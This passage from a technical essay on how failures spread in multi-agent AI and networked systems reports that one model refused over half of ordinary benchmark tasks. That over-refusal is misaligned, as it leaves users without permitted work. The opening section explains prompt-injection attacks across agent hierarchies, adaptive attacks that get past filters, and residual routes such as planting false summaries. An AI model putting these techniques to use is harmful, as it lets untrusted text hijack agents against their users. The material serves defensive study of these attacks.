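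They also proved that this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more agents where at least one tool returns untrusted text and a user can ask an agent to call one tool and then use the result in a request to another agent. In any such hierarchy, some user request will let the untrusted text shape another agent's plan, even if every agent is secure on its own.

Multi-CaMeL, a proposed defense, gives each call between agents two channels. One carries instructions for the receiving agent's planner to read, and the other carries named values that the receiving agent's program can use without the planner seeing them. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's result, and values keep their labels as they pass between agents. Databases use the same separation of commands and data to prevent SQL injection.

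### Attacks blocked and tasks lost

AgentDojo is a standard test of such defences, with 97 ordinary office, banking, messaging and travel tasks and a set of planted attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues split its tools among two to four specialised agents under an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacked tasks for each combination of model and arrangement, and separately measured task completion without attacks.

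| Model | Attacks succeeding without CaMeL | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL on each agent | Tasks completed with multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

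On average, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, in 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL stopped about nine more attacks out of 4,745 than CaMeL on each agent did, all of them boundary laundering. The proof supports the second channel better than these nine cases do, because an attacker who knew about the weakness would target it.

The number of completed tasks falls sharply for the older models and less for the newer ones. Most of the lost tasks required an action that became clearly necessary only after a tool had returned its data, when the program was already fixed. Fable 5's figures are low for a different reason. It refused 52 of the 97 tasks even without an attack, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45, its completion rate fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%.

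GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in the benchmark unaided. Adding multi-CaMeL lowered its task completion by about 21 percentage points and brought no measured benefit. Whether the protection justifies that loss depends on attacks outside the benchmark. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the result doesn't show the model is immune, since large-scale adaptive testing has found successful attacks against every frontier model evaluated.

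Other single-agent tests of CaMeL differ on how much it impairs ordinary work. The survey *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all AgentDojo attacks with "comparable task performance". *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. On another benchmark, *Agent-Sentry* (2026) found that CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of legitimate work and took about six times as long to run as two alternatives. Both reruns come from the makers of rival defences, who had to adapt CaMeL or choose its settings.

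Differences in set-up could account for much of the gap. CaMeL's planner has to know the format of a tool's result in advance, and AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave it out, so CaMeL's score depends on whether the testers add it. The score also depends on the policies, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL with none. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that switching on the policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completed. A figure for CaMeL's usefulness therefore means little unless the model, tool descriptions and policies are also reported.

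### Separation in code and separation in a prompt

Many simpler defences rely on the model to separate instructions from data. Designers put markers around outside text, repeat the user's request after it, or tell the model to ignore any instructions it finds there. But such a rule is text in the same input as the attack, and the model may follow either. Filters for suspicious passages also rely on a model's judgement of text the attacker wrote. CaMeL's interpreter, by contrast, applies its rules regardless of what the models conclude.

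Defences that stop fixed attacks can fail when attackers adapt. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences against a language model that rewrote its injections after learning only whether earlier ones had worked. Five defences kept the success rate of fixed attacks near zero on a GPT-4o-mini agent, but only Progent, which restricts the agent's tool calls with programmed rules, also kept it near zero for adapted attacks. PIGuard, a purpose-built filter, blocked every fixed attack on that agent but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones. Ma and colleagues also cite earlier work in which attackers with full knowledge of the defence and access to the model's weights succeeded more than 90% of the time against many published defences.

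Progent still uses a language model to update its rules, and its developers tested attacks on that part. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), they reported success rates of roughly 0.5% to 4.2%. Even the lower rate matters if an attacker can plant many documents, because 200 independent attempts at 0.5% each give about a 63% chance of at least one success.

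Code that enforces security rules can also contain mistakes. Garby and colleagues found information flows that CaMeL's labels miss. Suppose a program starts with a marker set to "rich" and clears it only if a customer's secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips the clearing step. CaMeL labels variables only on steps that the program runs, so the marker stays labelled as public although it now reveals something about the balance, and the program may send it to anyone. Garby and colleagues built an alternative interpreter with machine-checked proofs about where information can flow, similar to the seL4 proofs for a kernel. An agent built on it resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does without policy checks.

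### What an attacker can still do

The supervisor's summary can still be false. An attacker who controls the report can make the quarantined model write that the area has no masts, and the email will go to the right person with every label correct. The harm then depends on whether she checks the claim against another source.

An attacker can also choose among the actions already in the plan. If the program postpones the flight when the report mentions high winds and otherwise uploads the route, whoever writes the report decides which happens. Longer plans contain more such choices. AgentDojo plans have about four branches and five tool calls on average, while *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports about 40 branches and 41 tool calls in plans for operating a desktop computer.

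The policies may be wrong or incomplete, and an interpreter will enforce even a mistaken rule, such as one that lets anyone receive the mission file. Some rules are also hard to express in CaMeL because it checks one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a rule that a security team must close or escalate every incident ticket before its work ends. Their extension checks the whole plan against such rules before any tool runs. If it finds a violation, it sends the planner an example so that the planner can write a better plan. The check treats loops cautiously and may reject some safe plans.

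CaMeL also trusts the user's request, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this trust as one of the system's main gaps. If the supervisor copies a paragraph from a malicious web page into her request, the planning model will treat it as her own words.

Safety and usefulness conflict more when the user's request is vague. Ma and colleagues found that attacks succeed far more often when the user names no action and tells the agent to do whatever the outside text requires. A planner also can't write out the steps of such tasks in advance. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites figures in which CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, a more open-ended benchmark. A supervisor who asks an agent to "follow the report's recommendations" gives the report's author authority over the agent, and no interpreter can determine which recommendations the supervisor would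 have accepted.

Strict separation can also introduce errors. Peters-Gill and colleagues saw some subagents return data for a similar machine or period when they could not find the data requested. The parent's program, written before the reply arrived, sometimes carried on with the wrong data. In flight planning, such a program might calculate battery use from another day's wind.

Systems often handle doubtful cases by asking a person. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Tests can hide this problem. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* measures its system's usefulness on the assumption that the user approves every disclosure. If the supervisor has to confirm dozens of harmless addresses a day, she will probably confirm the attacker's as well. Asking only before irreversible actions, such as uploading a route to a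 drone, would leave her more attention for each decision.

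## Overload, dependence and the right amount of connection

A failure can spread between modules even if every message is true and nobody is attacking. When one module stops, its work may shift to others and overload them. Others may also stop because they needed something it supplied.

Suppose a ground station runs ten copies of a vision model to analyse video from its drones, and each copy works at 85% of its capacity. If the copies share all the work and one crashes, the load on the other nine rises to 94% and they keep running. If a second crashes, the remaining eight would have to work at 106%, and if overload makes a copy crash, those eight soon crash too.

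The designers could instead divide the copies into five closed pairs. The first crash then pushes the other copy in its pair to 170% load, so both fail and a fifth of the video goes unanalysed. The other four pairs are unaffected, and a second crash loses at most another fifth. When all ten copies share the work, the first crash does no harm but a second stops the whole system.

### Load passed between networks

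Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, looked for the best amount of sharing between two networks. They used the sandpile model, a standard model of cascades in which grains of sand represent load. A computer drops grains one at a time on random points of a network, waiting for any toppling to stop before it drops the next. A point with three links topples when it holds three grains, sending one along each link, and those grains may topple its neighbours. One grain in a hundred vanishes on the way so that the sand doesn't pile up indefinitely.

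After many cascades, a point with three links is equally likely to hold zero, one or two grains, so a grain that lands on it has a one-in-three chance of toppling it. Since each toppling sends out three grains, it causes one further toppling on average. At that rate, most cascades die out quickly, but a few run through almost the whole network.

The researchers then joined two networks of 2,000 points, with three links per point inside each network. Every point also had a probability $p$ of a link to the other network. If each point has $z$ internal links, one toppling causes on average

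$$1-\frac{p}{1+z}\ \text{ topplings in its own network and }\ \frac{p}{1+z}\ \text{ in the other.}$$

With $z=3$ and $p=0.075$, these averages are 0.981 and 0.019. Losing 2% of the load at each step makes little difference to a short cascade, but by the fiftieth step it reduces the average number of topplings per step to about 39% of what it would have been, if none of the diverted load comes back. Usually little does, because most of the cascades it starts in the neighboring network are small.

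A cascade counted as large if it toppled more than half of one network. As $p$ rose from 0.0005 to 0.075 (from about one link between the networks to about 150), the chance of a large cascade in either network fell by about 70%. With more links, the chance rose again because load diverted to the neighbouring network returned more easily and that network's own large cascades spread across. Each new link also let the points hold more sand, so there was more load to move once a cascade began.

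Adding links between the two networks made the largest cascades across both of them bigger, mostly because the new links added capacity. When the researchers redirected existing links across the boundary instead, the largest cascades hardly changed. The growth was fairly small, but it means that two operators who each protect their own network can make the worst cascades across both networks worse.

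The best value of $p$ depends on the operator's goal and the network's capacity. Small cascades became steadily more common as connection between the networks increased, so an operator who cares only about those would do best to keep the network isolated. When one network had three internal links per point and the other had four, the smaller-capacity network did best at a $p$ of about 0.05 and the larger at about 0.3.

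Links inside one network gave no such protection against large cascades. The benefit came from having two partly separate reserves of capacity, which supports using modules with a few links between them. Brummitt and colleagues found the same pattern on the layouts of two real power grids in the south-eastern United States, where increasing the links between the grids from 0 to 8 and then 16 reduced the largest cascades within a grid. However, the sandpile model does not follow the laws of electricity, and the 0.075 figure comes from one artificial network, so it is no guide to how many links a computing service should have.

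*Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (Valdez, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2020) reviews a different overload model, in which every node has a fixed margin above its normal load. In networks where a few hubs carry most of the traffic, a random failure seldom starts a cascade, but losing the busiest hub does, because its traffic exceeds its neighbours' spare capacity. In a group of agents, the orchestrator may be that hub.

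### Parts that stop because others have stopped

Spare capacity does not help a part that has lost something it needs. Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues modelled this in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (2009), using a power network and a communications network. Each power station needs one particular communications node to control it, and that node needs the station's electricity. Each works only if its partner works and it is still connected to the main group of working nodes in its own network.

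Suppose an accident destroys some power stations at random. The communications nodes paired with them stop working. The loss also cuts some surviving stations off from the main power grid, so those stations and their paired nodes stop too. These losses cut more communications nodes off from their main group, which stops more power stations, and the failures continue until no more nodes are cut off.

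Let $p$ be the share of nodes that survive the accident, $k$ the average number of links per node within a network, and $P$ the share still working at the end. In a large random network, a node has a link to the working group with probability $1-e^{-kP}$. A single network needs this once, and two dependent networks need it in both:

$$P = p\,(1-e^{-kP}) \quad\text{(one network)}, \qquad P = p\,(1-e^{-kP})^2 \quad\text{(two)}.$$

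Solving these equations for an average of four links gives the following results.

| Nodes that survive the accident | Still working in a single network | Still working in each of two dependent networks |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 71% |
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 60% | 53% | none |
| 40% | 26% | none |

A single network keeps a working core as long as more than $1/k$ of its nodes survive, which is 25% here. The dependent pair needs $2.4554/k$, or 61.4%. As nodes are lost, a single network's core shrinks smoothly to nothing, whereas the pair still has about 31% of its nodes working just before it collapses completely. When 37% of the pair is working, losing one more node in every hundred would cause that collapse, although an operator might reasonably think the worst was over.

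Hubs help hold a single network together after random failures, but they make a pair of networks that depend on each other more vulnerable. A hub in one network may rely on a poorly connected node in the other and stop working when that node is cut off. Among interdependent networks with the same average number of links, those with a few large hubs therefore withstood less random damage.

Valdez and colleagues note that near the threshold the damage grows very slowly before it accelerates, so a small effort during that period could stop it. La Rocca, Stanley and Braunstein (2018), in *Strategy for stopping failure cascades in interdependent networks*, tested reconnecting cut-off groups to the main network before their failure spreads back. Without reconnection, two hub-based networks with about three links per node collapsed when 20% of nodes failed. With every cut-off group reconnected in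 time, they lasted until 80% had failed. This requires each group to have unused links, and somebody or something to act during the cascade. Drones that can switch radio partners might manage this, but a power company could not if it had to build a new line first.

### More modules, different collapse

These dependent networks had no internal divisions. *Resilience of Networks Formed of Interdependent Modular Networks* (Shekhtman, Shai and Havlin, 2018) studied dependent networks that were each divided into modules, like a country's power and communications networks divided among cities. A power station depended only on communications in its own city, but both networks also had links between cities. The simulated attacker removed the nodes with links to other cities first.

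With few modules, the system first split into separate cities that each kept working, and collapsed only after much more damage. With many modules, it collapsed in one step, because more nodes had outside links. In one example, two dependent networks have four links per node, and two nodes are 100 times as likely to be linked if they share a module. With two modules, only about 4% of the nodes have outside links. Removing those nodes splits the system in half, and each half works until about 38% of all nodes are gone. With ten modules, about 28% of the nodes have outside links, and collapse follows once about 33% of all nodes are gone. With twelve or more modules, the equations predict a single collapse, because a module can no longer survive losing all its nodes with outside links.

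Shekhtman and colleagues conclude that modular networks are more vulnerable to this attack, since an undivided pair holds together until about 39% of its nodes are gone. That conclusion holds if the system has to stay connected. But a fleet of drones divided into two groups, each with its own relay and ground computer, may still do most of its job after the groups lose contact. The split then contains the damage because each group's dependencies are internal. If each group's drones needed the other group's computer, the split would stop both groups.

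### Springtails and an aircraft engine

Ecologists had suggested since the 1970s that modular systems contain disturbances better, but Sales-Pardo (2017), in a commentary in *Science*, wrote that experimental evidence had been lacking. The commentary discussed *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact in experimental metapopulations* (2017), in which Gilarranz and colleagues studied springtails, insect-like animals a few millimetres long. The springtails lived in small connected containers and moved freely between them. The researchers sharply reduced the population of one container and measured the effect on the others.

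In strongly modular layouts, the effect stayed within the disturbed module. An earlier report on the work, *Networks on the workbench* (Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues, 2014), compares containers the same number of steps from the disturbance. Those in the disturbed module lost more animals than those outside it, so distance alone does not explain the result.

In a mathematical model of the springtails, more modular layouts supported smaller total populations when there was no disturbance, but even a small local disturbance was enough for the benefits of modularity to offset this loss. The 2014 report compared living populations and found no such loss.

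The experiment is good evidence that sparse links between modules can slow a real disturbance. A shortage spread as animals left fuller containers for emptier ones. This is closer to the heat in Simon's building than to a computer worm or a broken dependency. *Disturbance type determines how connectivity shapes ecosystem resilience* (2021), which reports tests with hermit crabs, explicitly distinguishes between these kinds of disturbance. Animals from unaffected areas can restock a damaged one if the two are well connected, but a disease spreads through the same connections.

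*The Failure Tolerance of Mechatronic Software Systems to Random and Targeted Attacks* (Kasthurirathna, Dong and colleagues, 2013) compared several ways to connect hardware and software in machines. One test joined the 54-component network of a Pratt & Whitney aircraft engine to an artificial software network of 233 parts. The researchers removed parts one at a time and tracked the size of the largest group still connected. A score of 100% means that the group lost only the removed part each time.

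| How hardware and software connect | Parts removed at random | Part on the most shortest paths removed first |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 79% | 27% |
| Bus (a shared line) | 75% | 27% |
| Star | 77% | 17% |
| Random | 78% | 32% |

None of the designed layouts did clearly better than random connections, and the star layout did worst when the attacker removed the most important parts first. The number of software parts mattered more than the layout. With random connections, the score under that attack fell from about 67% with 95 parts to 35% with 470.

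The score measures connection, not function, so it does not show that design is useless. In another test, a hardware network of five perfectly separate modules scored 24% under random failures, while less strictly modular versions scored 97% to 99%. Five modules with no links between them will always score badly, because the largest connected group is only a fifth of the system before anything fails. The separation that contains a failure therefore lowers the score. Kasthurirathna and colleagues distinguish the score from a system's ability to keep doing its job, and had not yet compared the two.

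### Services that stay overloaded

Large online services consist of many programs that call one another over a network, and AI products now depend on such services. Calls sometimes fail for trivial reasons, so programmers usually have the caller wait a set time and try again. This works very well for a single lost message.

Retrying requests to an overloaded service makes the overload worse. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this *retry storm* with a service that can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. A background task then takes up part of the machine and cuts its capacity to 600. Requests queue up, callers reach their time limits and send everything again, and the load doubles to 1,400. When the background task ends, capacity returns to 1,000, but the load is still 1,400. The service stays overloaded, running at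 full capacity but spending much of its time on answers whose callers have already given up.

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. In a *metastable failure*, a temporary shock pushes a system into a bad state that then sustains itself. Each part may be acting sensibly. The caller retries to get its answer and the server works through its queue in order, but only the combination keeps the overload going.

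A rough rule shows when a service is exposed. Let $L$ be its normal load, $C$ its capacity and $m$ the total number of times a caller tries. If $mL < C$, the service recovers by itself even when every caller uses every attempt. If $L < C < mL$, it runs well on ordinary days but may stay down after a shock. Under this rule, the service in the example is safe only below 500 requests a second, so it was already exposed at 700, although nothing appeared to be wrong. *Lecture 7 Dealing with Metastability*, a university lecture, describes a service with a load of 10,000, a capacity of 11,000 and three tries per caller that fails after a burst of 3,000 extra requests for three seconds. The lecture lists extra capacity as a cure, but by this rule the service would need nearly three times its current capacity.

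Retries at several levels multiply. If an orchestrator tries a failing agent three times, the agent tries its search tool three times, and the tool tries a database three times, one user request can become 27 database requests. Each level's programmer chose a modest limit, but modular design hides one module's internal decisions from the next, so anyone looking at a single module may not have seen the combined total.

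Huang and colleagues searched public incident reports from organisations of many sizes and found metastable failures well beyond Facebook, the source of the first examples. They classify 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in a decade as metastable. Large and unusual failures are more likely to appear in public reports, so this share does not show how common metastable failures are among all outages. Brooker (2021) thinks the 2021 paper overstates how new the idea is, since people in control engineering, health care and operations research have long known of similar problems. That seems fair, and it also means the mechanism does not depend on any particular kind of software.

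Engineers can look for the danger in advance. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) sketches a simple model that predicts whether a system has a bad state of this kind. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines mathematical models of queues with simulators and test versions of a service to find the conditions under which it becomes vulnerable. An ordinary test that shuts down one component on a quiet day would probably miss the problem, because the same shock is harmless at low load.

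### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, US Pacific time, a fault in AWS's Northern Virginia region disrupted a large part of the internet. According to the company's report, systems failed first because they depended on one that had failed, and then because they were overloaded.

The outage began with DynamoDB, a database service that many other services use. Programs reached the database through a list of network addresses. For safety, three independent copies of an automated program updated that list. One copy fell far behind and wrote an old version of the list over a newer one. Just then another copy was deleting old versions, and it deleted the one now in use. The database itself still worked, but it had no address left, so programs could not open new connections to it. Engineers had to restore the list by hand, which took less than three hours.

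The service that starts new virtual servers relied on the database to maintain its leases, which are temporary claims on physical machines. Many leases expired during the outage. When the database came back, the service tried to renew them all at once. The work took so long that attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue, so the service made no progress. AWS called this "congestive collapse", and its engineers had no established procedure for it. They eventually limited the incoming work and restarted some of the machines that managed the leases, and the leases were back about three hours after the database recovered.

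A backlog of network settings also meant that new servers started before the network was ready for them. Automatic health checks repeatedly marked equipment as faulty and then healthy, removing working capacity until engineers turned off automatic removal. Most of the disruption ended about 14 hours after it began. The original fault accounted for less than a quarter of that time, and problems during recovery accounted for the rest.

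The failure spread much less between regions than between services inside Northern Virginia. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, although updates from Virginia arrived late. Customers whose programs existed only in Virginia gained nothing from the other regions.

### Breakers, refusals and cells

A *circuit breaker* is code in the caller that counts failed calls. When too many fail, it blocks further calls for a while, then lets one trial call through and resumes normal calls if that succeeds. This ends the retry storm and keeps the caller from waiting for answers that won't come. The breaker only helps if the caller can do something useful in the meantime. A drone that loses its map server can fly on a stored map, so a breaker turns tight coupling into loose coupling. If the drone has no stored map, the breaker only makes it fail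 sooner. The failure limit is also hard to set, because a breaker that reacts to a few slow answers can cut off a healthy service.

*Load shedding* happens at the other end, where an overloaded service refuses some requests immediately, before doing any work on them. In the retry storm above, a service that receives 1,400 requests a second and refuses 400 can answer the other 1,000 on time. Only 700 of the requests arriving each second are new, so the retries soon clear. For this to work, refusing a request must take far less computing than answering it, and callers must not retry immediately. Someone also has to decide which requests to refuse. A ground station should drop routine video before a collision warning, so each request needs a reliable priority label. For language models, the number of requests is a poor measure of load, because one long task can take many times as much computing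 as a short question.

Callers can reduce the load by waiting longer after each failure, with some randomness in the delay so that they do not all retry at once. They can also keep to a retry budget, such as one retry for every ten ordinary requests. This would have limited the load in the example to about 770, well within the restored capacity of 1,000. The budget has to apply across all levels of the system, or retries will start multiplying again.

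Breakers and shedding limit what passes between parts that still depend on each other. *Cells* remove most of that dependence. Each cell is a complete copy of the service, with its own servers, database and queue, and handles a fixed share of the users. If a service has ten equal cells and one enters a retry storm, a tenth of the users lose the service. The five closed pairs of vision models at the ground station are cells.

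Cells need a router that sends each user to the right cell, and it has to be very simple because all users depend on it. They also need a rule that forbids, or at least strictly limits, sending a failed cell's work to the others. That rule is hard to keep in an emergency, when the failed cell's users are waiting and the other cells have spare capacity. Brummitt and colleagues' model suggests that some overflow is worth allowing, but the example of the ten copies shows how quickly it can become fatal. Each cell also needs its own reserve for busy periods, which costs more than one shared reserve. Engineers should update cells one at a time, so that a faulty update does not reach them all at once.

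### How far the network models apply to AI

Valdez and colleagues stress that such models show how a system might behave, not what a particular one will do. The mechanisms exist in AI systems, which queue requests, retry them and stop when a service they need is down. But the numerical thresholds depend on assumptions that fit some AI systems much better than others.

The thresholds are sharp only in very large networks. In a group of 30 drones, each with a 35% chance of being lost, the share that survives has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, so chance alone could put the group well above or well below the 61.4% threshold. A group of four agents has no meaningful threshold, and its designer can list what happens when each agent fails.

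The dependence model also treats any node connected to the main group as working. This assumption fits drones that relay one another's radio messages reasonably well, since a drone out of contact may be useless. The model fits best if each drone needs two networks at once, such as a radio network for orders and a separate one for measuring its position from its neighbours. It fits a group of language-model agents poorly, because the coding agent needs the file system in particular and gains nothing from a connection to the calendar. Random links are equally unrealistic there, because developers choose the links.

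Dependence in AI systems is not usually one-to-one either. Several agents often call the same model service, and all of them stop when it does, without a cascade. The equations for paired networks would not capture this. Designers can reduce this dependence by giving some agents a smaller model that runs locally, although its answers may be worse.

In the sandpile model, the total load stays almost constant as it moves. That assumption is reasonable for drones that take over a lost drone's search area, because the area does not grow, but it fails for software that retries, because each retry adds load. Agents can add load less predictably than ordinary programs. An agent that gets no answer from one tool may try three others, write a longer plan or ask another agent for help, and nothing in its code limits this. The orchestrator's software therefore has to enforce a budget for the whole task,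 counted in computing time as well as calls, and refuse further work when it runs out. To check whether the budget is low enough, engineers would have to cut off a needed service at peak load, restore it, and see whether the load returns to normal without their help.

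## Failures with a common cause

Engineers call the failure of several modules from one shared source a *common-cause failure*. For example, several agents may all stop because they call the same model service. Barriers between the agents would not prevent this, because the failure does not spread from one agent to another.

Modules that never exchange a message can still share sources of failure. Ten drones may run the same vision code, with the same bugs, and get updates from one server. Two vision models from different companies may have learned from the same photographs, hardly any of them taken in snow, or both companies may have started from the same published base model. Even two teams that write separate programs from one specification will both follow its mistakes. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) raise a similar concern about whole countries, whose power grids,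 transport and communications increasingly rely on AI from a handful of companies.

A graph of trust relationships leaves these shared sources out, because no drone has to control another for all ten to fail.

### The beta-factor model

In the 1970s, reliability engineers in the nuclear industry began to use a simple correction for shared causes. The *beta-factor model* assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each module's failures comes from causes that hit every module at once, and that the rest are independent. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the adoption probability for false claims.) If each of two channels fails with probability $p$, the chance that both fail is about

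$$\beta p + \bigl[(1-\beta)\,p\bigr]^2 .$$

With $p = 0.01$ and 5% of failures shared, the first term is 0.0005 and the second is 0.00009. The total is about 0.0006, six times the 0.0001 we would get if failures were independent.

| Channels | Chance that all fail, if independent | Chance that all fail, if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two | 0.0001 | 0.00059 |
| Three | 0.000001 | 0.00050 |
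| Four | 0.00000001 | 0.00050 |

Adding a third and fourth channel helps very little, because shared causes still disable all the channels. Making each channel more reliable does help, but shared causes limit the benefit. If each of two channels fails once in a thousand times, both fail with a probability of about 0.000051, which is 51 times what it would be if their failures were independent.

$\beta$ is hard to estimate for a newly trained model because there are no years of failure records to draw on, as engineers have for pumps and valves.

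### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Three copies of a program contain the same bugs, so running all three protects only against faults in the hardware. *N-version programming* is meant to protect against bugs too. Separate teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the programs and uses the majority answer. The method depends on the programs failing on different inputs.

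In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran a million more tests and compared each program's 241 results per test with those of a trusted version.

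Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on the same test in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 126 tests would be expected to have multiple failures (a figure worked back from the published statistic).

One shared mistake concerned three radar points on a straight line. The angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every test that the second failed. In another, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results when numbers are rounded. Each of their programs failed between 71 and 206 times for that reason, but only eight tests made more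 than one of them fail.

Programs from both universities shared faults, so distance between the teams did not prevent common failures. The programs were short, though, at no more than 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts, and left open whether it is still worth using.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

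*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already shown how such coincidences can arise between programmers who never meet. Eckhardt and Lee consider all the programs that competent people might write for a task. The share of these programs that fail on input $x$ is $\theta(x)$, which later writers call the difficulty of that input. A randomly chosen program fails on a randomly chosen input with probability $E[\theta]$, the average difficulty.

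Now choose two programs independently. On a particular input $x$, both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta^2] = \bigl(E[\theta]\bigr)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The squared mean is what independence predicts. The variance is the extra risk, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard.

Suppose a camera points into a low sun in one frame out of a hundred. Half of all vision programs fail on such a frame, and none fail on any other. Each program then fails on 0.5% of frames on average. If failures were independent across all frames, two programs would fail together on one frame in 40,000. They actually fail together on one in 400, a hundred times as often, because both face the low sun on the same frames. Neither program influences the other, and on any given low-sun frame their failures are independent.

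Voting can even increase failures. If 60% of programs fail on each frame taken in low sun, a majority vote among three programs chosen at random fails on 64.8% of those frames, and the share approaches 100% as more programs vote.

### Choosing a different method on purpose

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller replied in 1989 that the two programs need not come from the same population. If developers use method A for one and method B for the other, each method has its own difficulty function, and

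$$P(\text{both fail}) = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two different methods can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. For example, if the camera fails only in low sun, a radar struggles only in heavy rain, and those conditions never occur together, the two never fail on the same frame. Designers should therefore choose a second method for its different weaknesses, rather than have a second team repeat the first method and rely on luck.

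The later debate was largely about money. Les Hatton argued in the 1990s that several versions of a program are better value than one very good version, even if their failures overlap. His critics answered that he had assumed the advantage of voting would keep growing as the individual programs improved, and they used other people's data to show that it may not. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in debugging, which makes each version more reliable but may also make the versions more alike. Years later Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, still called the matter debatable.

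The method was rarely used because it was expensive. On his blog, Regehr suggests avoiding this cost by using existing independent programs, such as the dozens of C compilers. Language models now offer another way to avoid it, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun using them to generate many versions of a program from one specification.

### The experiment repeated with coding agents

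In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to five coding tools running a total of 23 models, and asked for the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed on 429, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs written in different languages or by different tools still failed on the same tests. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical error. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

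Voting still reduced failures. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three, the average number of failures was 131, compared with 387 for a single program. This comparison overstates the benefit of voting, because one very bad program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for 218 of the 387. The share that failed at least once is a fairer measure, and it fell from 44% of single programs to 32% of groups. All 11 programs from one tool, OpenAI's Codex, passed the million tests without a failure, so any one of them alone did as well as the best group. But a buyer could not have learned this from the 200 entry tests. The problem is also 40 years old and public, so the models may have seen solutions to it in training.

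In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems fully solved from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved less than 30% of that possible gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the prompt.

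### How often language models make the same mistake

There are several ways to measure shared errors, and the results are easy to misread. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. On one set of questions, with 71 models, the rate averaged 60%, compared with 33% if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options, it was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, as did more accurate models, including those from different companies.

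These chance figures assume that every wrong option is equally likely to be chosen. Exam writers try to make some wrong options especially plausible, so two models with nothing in common could choose the same one. This is another possible explanation for the agreement, but a system that takes a vote fails whatever the cause. The measure also leaves out how often two models are wrong on the same question, which may be rare for very accurate models.

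Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from all the questions instead. Accurate models agree often simply because they are both right, so their metric, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}} .$$

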